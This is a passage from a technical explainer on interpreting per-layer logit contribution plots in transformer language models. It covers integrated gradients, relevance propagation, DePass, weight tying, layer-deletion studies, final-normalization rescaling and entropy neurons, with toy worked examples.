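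A layer can also write information that becomes readable only after later layers have processed it. That information then counts toward the later layers' scores, a limitation that *IG-Lens* acknowledges. The paper advises readers who want a layer's total causal effect to use a decomposition like direct logit attribution. This is poor advice, because direct logit attribution measures only a direct effect and also leaves out the routes through later layers. *IG-Lens* also proposes a causal test. If most of a token's probability appears at one layer, altering that layer should lower the probability more than altering other layers. The paper outlines this test but reports no results.

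### Integrated gradients and layer conductance

The integral in *IG-Lens* comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients to divide a prediction among the features of the input, such as the pixels of an image. An ordinary gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in a feature, so it can be zero even for a feature that matters. In one of the paper's examples, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

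Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a network $F$ and feature $i$, the score is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output on the input $x$ and the output on the baseline $x'$. This property is called completeness. Each feature's score is the part of that difference assigned to it, so the scores depend on the choice of baseline. For images, the baseline is often a black picture, and for text it may be a vector of zeros in place of each embedding.

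Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the idea to units inside the network. The conductance of a hidden unit $y$ is the part of the integrated gradients that passes through it:

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) showed that this equals integrating gradients at the hidden layer, along the path its units take as the input moves away from the baseline.

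The conductances of all units in any one hidden layer sum to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. In a transformer, the equivalent of a hidden layer is the whole residual stream at one depth, so a plot of total conductance at each depth would have bars of equal height. This completeness property divides the change in output among the units of one layer, but not among layers. An analyst could instead compute conductance for each sublayer's output and get bars of different heights. Those bars would not generally sum to the change in output, because some influence bypasses a given sublayer and some passes through several.

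### Methods that propagate a decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output. It starts with the logit and distributes it over the units of the layer below, then over the layer below that, until it reaches the input. At a linear step, where unit $i$ with value $z_i$ supplies $z_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, each unit receives relevance $R$ in proportion to what it supplied:

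$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. The total at every depth equals the logit, apart from shares that go to bias terms, so the totals cannot rank the layers, as with conductance. The method can be used to divide the logit among tokens or neurons at a given depth.

Attention and normalization are not linear, so each version of the method needs additional rules for them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard version and a newer one, AttnLRP, with ALTI-Logit, a separate method that also splits the logit into additive parts. All three hold the normalization scale constant. The standard version and ALTI-Logit also hold the attention weights constant. AttnLRP instead splits the relevance of each product equally between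 the attention weight and the value it multiplies, and traces the weight's half back to the vectors that determined the weight. ALTI-Logit stops tracing back at the MLPs, so the contributions that sum to its logit come from both input tokens and MLP outputs.

Arras and colleagues tested these methods on about 29,000 examples in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They scored each method by how highly it ranked the verb's subject among the input tokens, where 1 means that the subject always came first. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 and AttnLRP 0.63. On Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit scored 0.62 and AttnLRP 0.81. They could not explain this reversal. Their test checks the scores against grammar and does not intervene on the model, which may use other words as clues to the verb's number.

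DePass works forward. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, split the residual stream at some depth into parts, for example one for each attention head of a layer and one for everything else, and carry each part separately through the remaining layers. They fix the attention weights, the normalization scales and the activation of every MLP neuron at their values from the original run. Attention then acts on each part independently. A neuron's output needs a rule to divide it, and DePass gives part $c_m$ the fraction

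$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{f \cdot c_m}}{\sum_{k} e^{f \cdot c_k}}$$

where $f$ is the vector of the neuron's input weights. At the end, the contributions of the parts sum exactly to the logit. They answer how much of the logit comes from each part, including what later layers copy or compute from it. An ordinary bar would credit that later work to the later layers.

Any other fractions that add up to one would make the sum just as exact. Hong and colleagues describe their rule as heuristic in origin, and they tested it against two alternatives on factual prompts with Llama-2-7b-chat. Masking the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores changed the probability of the correct answer by an average of 81% under their rule, and by 65% and 59% under the alternatives. When they zeroed attention heads and neurons in order of their scores, accuracy fell faster than when they chose components by the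 length of their outputs or by activation times gradient. Unlike the exact sum, these experiments are evidence that the scores carry causal information.

DePass fixes the attention weights, so it cannot measure the effect a head has by changing them. In the GPT-2 circuit that Wang and colleagues found, for example, some heads matter because they direct later heads away from the repeated name, and DePass does not capture this influence. Standard relevance propagation and ALTI-Logit have the same limitation.

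### Does an exact sum make a score causal?

Scores that add up exactly to the change in output don't necessarily measure the effect of intervening on each variable. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the variables could be switched from baseline to input, assigns half to each. Both sets of scores add up exactly, and they call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Setting either variable back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a total effect of 1, even though integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 0.

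A score also doesn't need an exact sum to track interventions. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern, from an image-recognition network and recorded the drop in the predicted label's score. Over 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with that drop, while activation times gradient, which lacks completeness, reached 0.92. The researchers consider this comparison biased in favour of the gradient, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient in a single large step. That objection is fair if the aim is to judge conductance in general, but the incomplete score is still the better predictor of the effect of removing one filter. This result may not carry over to transformers.

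Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found a similar gap between credit and causation in a language model. Their method, UNPACK, traces the logit backward and, unlike DePass, also gives credit to components that influence where a head attends. On 100 prompts of the kind Wang and colleagues used, it recovered three connections between groups of heads that path patching had established in GPT-2 small. But it also gave high credit to components in the first layer, even on control prompts in which no name repeats. Heads of the known circuit in the third to seventh layers were among the credited components 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term, which contributes to every output whether or not the model is doing the task. Detecting this required matched prompts without the task,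 and none were available for a second task, which tests whether the model continues with a larger number.

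## Reading the bars of the embedding and the first layer

In Nguyễn's chart for gemma-2b, the embedding adds a large amount to the logit of "Paris", and the first attention sublayer subtracts about as much. The bars for the other eight capitals follow the same pattern. The meaning of this pattern depends largely on how the model's embedding matrix relates to its unembedding matrix.

### Tied weights and self-prediction

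Some models use weight tying, where a single matrix both embeds tokens and scores them at the output, so each token has the same vector in both places. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) names GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that do this, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists tying as Gemma's default setting. Among newer models, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 tie their matrices, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep them separate, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026).

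Tying gives the last token of the prompt a high score as its own successor. Let $E_t$ be the vector of that last token $t$, let $E_y$ be the vector of a candidate $y$, and let $s$ be any factor by which the model multiplies its embeddings. The embedding's bar is then

$$\text{DC}_0(y) = \frac{s\,(\gamma \odot E_t)}{\sigma(h)} \cdot E_y$$

When $y = t$, the dot product is a sum of squares weighted by $\gamma$, so it is positive if the weights are. Without $\gamma$, it is the squared length of $E_t$, and no other vector of the same length has a larger dot product with $E_t$. The embedding therefore pushes a tied model toward repeating the token it has just received.

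Models with separate input and output matrices have no such built-in tendency. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's input vector with its output vector in two untied models and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. In a tied model, the similarity is 1 by definition. A few tokens' input vectors could still give those same tokens high scores, but the averages rule out a general tendency.

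Self-prediction can continue well past the first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) applies the logit lens to BLOOM and OPT-125M, two models with tied weights. In more than half of the layers, the top-ranked token is often the input token instead of a plausible next word.

Nguyễn tentatively explains the gemma-2b chart as self-prediction, but this accounts for only part of the chart. Self-prediction would produce a tall bar for "is", the last token of the prompt. It doesn't explain why "Paris", which has a different vector, would score highly, let alone why nine capitals would score about equally.

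### Scaling and a shared direction

Gemma also enlarges its embeddings before the first layer. In the Keras version, the source file *gemma backbone* multiplies each token's vector by the square root of its number of entries, which is about 45 for gemma-2b's 2,048-entry vectors. With the final scale frozen, the bar is about 45 times what it would be without this scaling. But the same factor applies to every candidate, so it cannot explain why cities score highly, and training may have compensated for it by making the entries of the embedding matrix smaller.

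An analyst who takes the embedding straight from the matrix, instead of recording the vector that enters the first layer, omits this factor and gets a bar 45 times too small. Comparing the sum of the bars with the model's own logit would expose the error.

A better candidate for the equal spikes is a direction that many token vectors share. Write each vector as a common part $\mu$ plus a part of its own, so that $E_y = \mu + r_y$. Ignoring $\gamma$ and the scale factors, the embedding's score for $y$ is

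$$E_t \cdot E_y = \mu \cdot \mu + r_t \cdot \mu + \mu \cdot r_y + r_t \cdot r_y$$

The first two terms are the same for every candidate, and $\mu \cdot \mu$ is always positive. If the common part is long compared with the individual parts, the whole vocabulary gets nearly the same positive score. A small example has three tokens whose vectors all begin with a 2:

| Token | Vector | Score when the last token is "is" | Score without the shared 2 |
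|---|---|---|---|
| is | (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| London | (2, 0, −1) | 4 | 0 |

The shared entry accounts for the whole score of both cities. Self-prediction adds 1, and only for "is".

For gemma-2b this explanation is an inference, because Nguyễn did not measure how much the token vectors have in common. A 2024 study by Machina and Mercer, cited by Lopardo and colleagues, gives it some indirect support. The study found less anisotropy in the untied Pythia models than in tied ones, meaning that the untied models' vectors clustered less around a common direction. However, it concerns the models' representations in general, not Gemma's embedding matrix.

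### The opposite bar that follows

Nguyễn suggests that the first attention sublayer has to offset the embedding's self-prediction. This explanation is reasonable but limited. Ordinary text rarely repeats a token immediately, so a tied model has to remove the push toward repetition somewhere.

A broader proposal is that the embedding supplies a default guess about the next token, which early layers cancel once they have processed the context. The logits of a transformer with no layers would depend only on the current token. At best, it could learn which tokens usually come next, giving "York" a high logit after "New". The embedding's direct path may keep this role in a full model. In a sentence about a new car, later components would then have to lower the logit of "York".

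Tying limits how well the embedding can do this. A dot product is the same in either order, so apart from the final scale, the embedding gives "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". "New York" is far more common than "York New", but a tied model needs at least one layer to reflect that. The proposal also fits the gemma-2b chart poorly. Many words can follow "is", so a default guess would be unlikely to give nine capital cities high and nearly equal scores.

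If the spike comes from a shared direction, the first layer could cancel it without using the context. An attention head's weights sum to one, and the vector at every position contains the shared direction, so the head picks up roughly the same amount of it wherever it attends. The head's output matrix could map this to the opposite direction, which would lower all the logits by about the same amount. (A constant bias could have the same effect in some models, but Gemma's default configuration has none in its attention sublayers.) This would produce the equal negative bars in Nguyễn's chart, but the chart does not test whether it happens.

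Each bar is a projection onto one direction, so opposite bars for the embedding and a first-layer sublayer don't show that one vector cancels the other. The two vectors can still differ in every other direction. To show that the sublayer's projection is negative because of the embedding, researchers have to alter the embedding and see whether the sublayer's output changes with it.

### How to check an embedding spike

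The explanations predict different results if the analyst changes the candidate tokens, the prompt or the model:

| Change | Self-prediction | Shared direction | Default next-token guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the last token itself | Much taller bar than other words | Bar about as tall as other words | Tall only if the token often follows itself |
| Plot unrelated words | Short bars | Bars about as tall as the cities' | Height depends on how often each word follows |
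| Plot Paris minus London | Little or nothing left | Little or nothing left | Little left unless one city follows "is" more often |
| Use a different last token | Spike moves to the new token | Spike hardly changes | Bars change with the new token |
| Use an untied model | Spike goes away | Spike remains only if both matrices share the direction | Spike may remain |

Plotting the logit difference takes the least compute of these checks, since it doesn't require running the model again. If the first two bars nearly vanish from the plot of Paris minus London, they shift both cities' logits by about the same amount, as in the toy model. A plot of centred logits would show whether the whole vocabulary shares that shift.

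An analyst can change the last token by ending the prompt with "is called" instead of "is", which keeps "Paris" a sensible answer. As a control, the analyst can replace "France" with "Italy" in the original prompt. The last token is still "is", so the embedding writes the same vector at the final position, and its bar for "Paris" can change only through the final normalization scale.

Comparing tied and untied models is harder because they usually differ in other ways too. Lopardo and colleagues used three pairs. OLMo-1B (tied) and OLMo-1B-0724 (untied) have the same core architecture but were trained on different versions of a dataset. GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) were trained on the same data and are close in size. Qwen3-8B (untied) is twice the size of Qwen3-4B (tied). A spike that appears in all three tied models and none of the untied ones would be good evidence that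 tying causes it.

### Why the bar cannot measure the embedding's importance

The control with "Italy" also shows why the "Embed" bar is a poor guide to the embedding's importance. Changing the country should change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so the embedding of the country's name has a decisive effect on the output. Yet the bar stays the same, apart from a change of scale, because the country's embedding affects the logits only through attention, not directly.

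Even for the last token, the bar doesn't capture the embedding's total effect, because every later sublayer at that position also takes the embedding as part of its input. In the three-layer toy model, when the embedding is zeroed, $x_1$ stays at zero, no layer writes anything, and the difference between the Paris and London logits falls from 3 to 0. Zeroing layer 1 leaves the stream at (10, 0), so layers 2 and 3 write what they wrote before and the difference is still 3. The embedding and layer 1 have nearly opposite bars for Paris and identical bars for the difference, but the preference for Paris depends entirely on the embedding and not at all on layer 1.

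Lopardo and colleagues' study of tied models gives another reason not to read a tall embedding bar as a large share of the prediction. They found that the matrix shared by the input and output mainly serves the output. After they fitted a linear map between each pair of matrices, the tied OLMo matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. When they trained a tied model from scratch, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's gradient by five increased the matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix, as expected if the imbalance is the cause, but only from 0.216 to 0.222.

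A tied embedding scores its own token highly by construction, but in the OLMo models that Lopardo and colleagues tested, it was a worse basis than an untied one for predicting the model's output. They used the tuned lens, a method from Belrose and colleagues that applies a learned linear map and adds a constant vector before the unembedding at each depth, to correct for differences in how layers represent the same information. At the input to the first layer, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the final one was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. (The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities match.) Lopardo and colleagues had one training run per setting, and they caution that later layers may make up for the difference.

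### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured total effects by deleting layers one at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped neighbouring layers, for example by running layer 5 before layer 4. They compared each altered model with the original on a million tokens of varied text, using the divergence between their output probabilities and the share of positions where both ranked the same token first.

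| Layers | Result of deleting or swapping |
|---|---|
| First | Catastrophic in every model, with probability spread over many tokens |
| Middle | Small changes, and swapping did less damage than deleting |
| Last | Large damage overall, but after a swap GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions |

According to the paper's abstract, models keep 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token when researchers alter a layer, but that range cannot include the first layer. A 2025 revision extends the study to 16 models, adding Microsoft's Phi models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. On three standard benchmarks, the models did badly after changes to the first or last layer and held up well after changes to the middle layers.

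Belrose and colleagues had already run a deletion test on Pythia 6.9B. They skipped each of its 32 layers in turn and measured the average loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other made a "nearly imperceptible" difference. They note that earlier work on residual networks for image recognition also found the first layer exceptionally important, so the pattern may not be specific to language.

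The two studies disagree somewhat about the last layer, perhaps partly because they measured different things. A layer can change the probabilities of many tokens without much effect on the average loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next.

Averages can also make a layer look more dispensable than it is, so Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change at any position instead. Removing a layer that the model needs for one token in a thousand would hardly affect the average loss, but that layer could be essential to the prediction a contribution plot analyzes.

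The newest model families in the study by Lad and colleagues date from 2024, and the largest models tested from those families have only 3 billion parameters. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Qwen 3, released in 2025, but they were studying how layers depend on one another and did not repeat the comparison of average damage. It is an open question whether the first layer stands out as much in the largest models of 2026.

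### Is the first layer part of the embedding?

Lad and colleagues infer from the damage caused by removing the first layer that it is "an extension of the embedding". In their view, it converts the token vector into the form the rest of the network uses. Without this conversion, later layers receive inputs unlike those they received in training.

The swaps support this interpretation better than the deletions do. In a swap, both layers still run and write to the stream, so a missing output cannot fully explain the damage. The second layer has to process the raw embedding, and the first layer has to process what the second produced. Swapping layers does little harm in the middle of the model but is catastrophic at the start.

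Attention heads in the first layer can take in earlier tokens, and Lad and colleagues themselves report that early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. The paper's claim that the first layer depends only on the current token is therefore too strong. It does hold for the first MLP in the Pythia models, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP receives the embedding without attention's output. In GPT-2, attention runs first, and the MLP receives its output along with the embedding.

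The deletion results also help interpret the negative bar in the gemma-2b chart, because they suggest that the first layer does more than cancel the self-prediction caused by tied weights. If that were its only crucial role, Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, should still work without its first layer, but deleting it is catastrophic. A model that had lost only its means of cancelling self-prediction should confidently repeat the input token, but Lad and colleagues found that the probability was spread over many tokens.

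Even so, cancelling a large vector can matter a great deal in a real model. In the toy model, the stream after layer 2 is (1, 2), or (10, 2) if the analyst deletes layer 1. If we divide each vector by its root mean square, as normalization does before the next sublayer, the second entry becomes 1.26 with layer 1 and 0.28 without it. The information that separates Paris from London is still there, but the next sublayer receives it at less than a quarter of its usual strength. The same could happen in an untied model whose embeddings share a large common part.

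If deleting the first layer ruins the model's prediction, the rest of the model depends on that layer's output. But the same deletion ruins predictions on all kinds of text, so it isn't evidence that the output contains anything about the capital of France. The deletion also removes attention and the MLP together, so we can't tell from it which of the two sublayer bars belongs to the part that matters.

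Belrose and colleagues describe a further problem with replacing a vector by zeros. Suppose the first layer added the same vector to the stream on every prompt, and later layers relied on it. Replacing the layer's output with zeros would cause severe damage, even though that output carried no information about the prompt. Replacing it with its average over many prompts would cause no damage. Belrose and colleagues therefore used averages instead of zeros in their causal experiments, where they removed single directions from the stream.

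## Reading the bars of the last layers

A late layer has few layers after it through which to affect the output indirectly, so its bar captures more of its total effect than the embedding's bar does. But a late layer can change a logit by several points without changing which token has the highest logit.

### Why late bars are often tall

A bar's height depends on how long the component's vector is and on how closely it points in the target token's direction. The formula for the direct contribution makes this explicit if we write the dot product as lengths times a cosine:

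$$\text{DC}_i(y) = \lVert c_i \rVert \cdot \cos(c_i,\ \gamma \odot w_y) \cdot \frac{\lVert \gamma \odot w_y \rVert}{\sigma(h)}$$

The last factor is the same for every component, so only the length and the cosine can make one layer's bar taller than another's.

Later layers usually write longer vectors. Lad and colleagues measured the length of each MLP's output in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and in all of them it grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the sublayers' outputs grow more slowly than the residual stream, so in the second half of the model they are short relative to the stream. But a bar's height depends on the output's own length, not its length relative to the stream. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 10, and a late layer writes one of length 40 into a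 stream of length 400. The early vector is half as long as its stream, and the late vector is a tenth as long. But if both vectors have the same cosine with the direction for "Paris", the late layer's bar is eight times as tall.

Later layers also write more in directions that the unembedding uses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) shows this for single MLP neurons by multiplying each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. Most neurons affect many tokens a little, but some strongly affect a small set of tokens and barely affect the rest. These are called prediction neurons if they raise the logits of that set and suppression neurons if they lower them. Both kinds can be found automatically by high kurtosis, which means that the effects on a few tokens are far from the average. The sign of the skew distinguishes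 prediction neurons (mostly positive effects) from suppression neurons (mostly negative effects).

Almost all the later-layer neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models are prediction neurons or variants of them. GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding, which might have caused this pattern, but five Pythia models gave largely the same results.

Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons at every depth. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model, peak in number about 85% of the way through, and then decline. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers and are densest there. The Phi models have the most, with prediction neurons making up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%. Their density of prediction neurons is five to eight times that of GPT-2 and three to seven times that of Pythia.

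These counts help explain why late bars are tall in both directions, but they don't show that late neurons matter more. The classification uses only a neuron's weights and the unembedding. Like the plot, it misses early neurons whose output affects the prediction only after later layers have processed it.

### Where the bar is closest to the total effect

Bars come closest to measuring causal importance in the last layers. The output of the last MLP passes only through the final normalization and the unembedding, so it has no indirect effect through later layers. It also can't affect predictions at other positions in the same run, because only attention moves information between positions and no attention follows.

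In the toy model, the bar matches the effect of zeroing the last layer but not the layer before it. Layer 3, the last, has a bar of −1 in the plot of Paris minus London, and zeroing it raises the difference from 3 to 4. Layer 2 has a bar of 4, but zeroing it lowers the difference by only 3, from 3 to 0, because layer 3 normally removes a quarter of what layer 2 writes, and that removal disappears too.

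In GPT-2, the last MLP's output can depend on the attention sublayer before it, so that sublayer's bar can still differ from its total effect, as layer 2's does. In Pythia, the two sublayers run in parallel, so the MLP's output doesn't depend on the attention sublayer in the same layer.

Even so, Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) found that bars in the last layer of Pythia-1B often overstate the effect of an intervention. Across a million tokens, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. For many heads, including some in the last layer, the logit fell by less than the head's bar. After Pythia's last layer, only the final normalization can respond to the change.

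### How the final normalization changes the effect

Let $S$ be the normalization divisor in the original run and $S'$ the divisor after the intervention. Before division, the logit $z$ corresponds to $S z$. If the intervention changes the component's direct contribution by $\Delta\text{DC}$, measured with the original divisor, the undivided value becomes $S(z + \Delta\text{DC})$. Dividing by $S'$ and subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

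$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DC}$$

The first term rescales the logit that was already there. The second is the change the bar predicts, also rescaled. (Constant bias terms do not rescale, so $z$ leaves them out.)

Suppose the logit is 15, the intervention removes a direct contribution of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. With the same ratio, removing a component whose bar is below about 0.29 would raise the logit.

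A component doesn't have to be unusually large to produce a ratio of 1.02. If it is at right angles to the rest of the stream, it needs to be about a fifth as long as the rest. If it points the same way, 2% is enough. Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often write in similar directions, particularly when a head strongly favours the right token and other components probably favour it too. Removing the head then shortens the stream, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length.

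The formula also works when a logit difference replaces the logit. In the following table, the component writes 0.5 toward "Paris" and nothing toward the alternative, and the ratio is again 1.02.

| Output | Value before | Change predicted by the bar | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Paris | 15 | −0.5 | −0.21 |
| Paris minus a token 10 logits behind | 10 | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| Paris minus a token 3 logits behind | 3 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

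The bar is most accurate when the two candidates are close, because there is a smaller difference to rescale. This is another reason to plot a logit difference against a serious competitor.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio in one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. They ran the model over a million tokens and kept the 2% on which the head's bar was tallest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zeros. In another last-layer head of the same model, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's bar was positive.

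The paper estimates that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect across several models and many layers. It rightly describes this as an indication of direction rather than a precise figure, because the estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head's bar is tallest, and the value for each token was capped between 0 and 100% because uncapped values were too extreme to average. The paper notes that, because of the cap, the figure could partly mean that rescaling exceeds the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere it gives the 30% as a share of a different quantity, self-repair, which is the total amount by which the model makes up for the lost head.

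Baroni and colleagues found an average gap of 49% in GPT-2 small, but they compared heads over all tokens and counted errors in both directions, so the two percentages don't conflict. As a control, they fine-tuned the model for the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm. The gap in that model was 58%, so the gap closed because LayerNorm was removed, not because of the fine-tuning.

An analyst can avoid the problem for the last sublayer without rerunning the model. Baroni and colleagues' calculation, with the divisor recomputed, gives the exact effect of zeroing that sublayer.

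### Neurons that matter with almost no bar

If a component writes in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, its bar is zero for every token, but its output still makes the residual stream longer. Suppose the stream has length 5 and a neuron adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to it. The new length is 13, so after the final normalization every logit shrinks to 5/13 of its value (ignoring biases). The tokens stay in the same order, but a lead of 4 logits falls to about 1.5, and with two candidates the probability of the leading token falls from 98% to 82%.

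Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that trained models contain such neurons, called entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is 1 bit when two tokens have a probability of 50% each and about 0.08 bits when they have 99% and 1%. Earlier researchers had noticed that some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 had large output weights but little effect on the logits. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so these weights would be unlikely to stay large unless the neurons did something useful.

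To see where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the factors drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The unembedding therefore maps the last dozen or so directions to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into them.

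They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the loss twice, first letting the normalization divisor respond and then freezing it. The frozen measurement corresponds to what a contribution plot shows. They compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two measurements did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, leaving only a small fraction of it for some.

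One of the strongest, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small, seems to hedge the model's predictions. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents a large loss when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token. For example, after the token "Mes" in a web text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss. The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, which lets it predict the second half with high confidence. Capping the neuron at its average activation from the first half reduced the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. Disabling an induction head in the sixth layer made the neuron much less active, so the head affects the model's confidence through a neuron whose own bar is close to zero.

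Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Normalization accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but about 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Models also seem able to do without this normalization mechanism. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from four sizes of GPT-2, the entropy neurons stopped working, but the loss on filtered test text rose by at most about 0.1. On unfiltered text, the largest model's average loss was 130 instead of 2.4 because it failed badly on a few unusual sequences, although the median barely changed. Baroni and colleagues attribute these failures to extreme overconfidence.

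An entropy neuron's influence appears in the other components' bars of a contribution plot. The neuron lengthens the final residual stream, which increases the divisor $\sigma(h)$ and shortens every bar. A reader can't tell from the plot which component caused this.

"Confidence" here means only how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which studies the confidence a model states in words, distinguishes this adjustment at the output from how a model estimates its confidence while answering.

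### Choosing the answer, restating it or adjusting confidence

A late layer with a tall bar may have determined which token won, added to an existing lead, or raised or lowered the model's confidence. The following three cases each have two candidate tokens, a frozen scale, and a last layer with a bar of height 3.

| Lead of Paris before the last layer | Bar for Paris minus London | Final lead | Probability of Paris | What the layer does |
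|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3 | 2 | 27% → 88% | Changes the answer to Paris |
| 3 | +3 | 6 | 95% → 99.8% | Adds to an existing lead |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | 99.8% → 95% | Makes Paris less certain |

Removing the layer changes the top token only in the first case. For the last sublayer, an analyst can check this from the bars alone by subtracting its contribution from every token's logit and seeing which token is then highest. Freezing the scale does not affect the order of the logits, because by the formula above, the true logits after removal are $(S/S')(z + \Delta\text{DC})$, and multiplying them all by the same positive number preserves their order. However, biases do not rescale, so they could reverse a near tie. The check has to cover the whole vocabulary, since the token that would become highest may not be in the plot.

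Removing any earlier layer can change what later components compute, so the analyst has to intervene on that layer and run the rest of the model. The analyst should report both the top token and its probability, because the probability can change while the top token stays the same. When Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers of GPT-2, the top token mostly stayed the same.

If the top token stays the same after a layer is removed, the layer was not necessary for the choice, but it may still have contributed to it. Suppose "Paris" trails "London" by 1 logit and each of three late layers adds 2, for a final lead of 5. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 3, while removing all three leaves "London" ahead by 1. Lad and colleagues suspect that the second half of a model works roughly like this, with many components contributing to the choice of token. To test the idea, they trained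 simple classifiers on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several prediction or suppression neurons did better than those that used one. This shows that the neurons hold complementary information, but not that the model combines it as the classifiers do.

Some evidence suggests that late layers mostly restate and refine what the model has already computed. Csordás and colleagues tested single questions, replacing the residual stream at one token position and one depth with an average vector to find out up to what depth the model uses the information there. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing it at the tokens of a simple arithmetic question affected the answer until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. By then, the position that predicts the answer had apparently already received the information it needed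 from the question. The results were less clear for a question that requires two facts, and Qwen 3 models used more of their layers.

This evidence doesn't extend to every task. In Nguyễn's example, the head that carries the answer from "France" is in layer 15 of an 18-layer model, and the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name are also near the end. In both cases late layers add information that distinguishes the candidate answers, so readers can't assume that their bars show only refinement.

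Entropy curves can help to identify changes in confidence. Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and calculated the entropy of the resulting probabilities. In some Pythia models, entropy rises in the final layers, which means that those layers make the prediction less certain. They link this to suppression neurons, which could be lowering the leading token, but they did not disable those neurons to check. Unlike the bars, the curve also includes the effect of a longer stream, because the logit lens normalizes the stream at each depth. If entropy rises at the last layer and the layer's bars for the leading candidates don't explain it, normalization is a likely cause.

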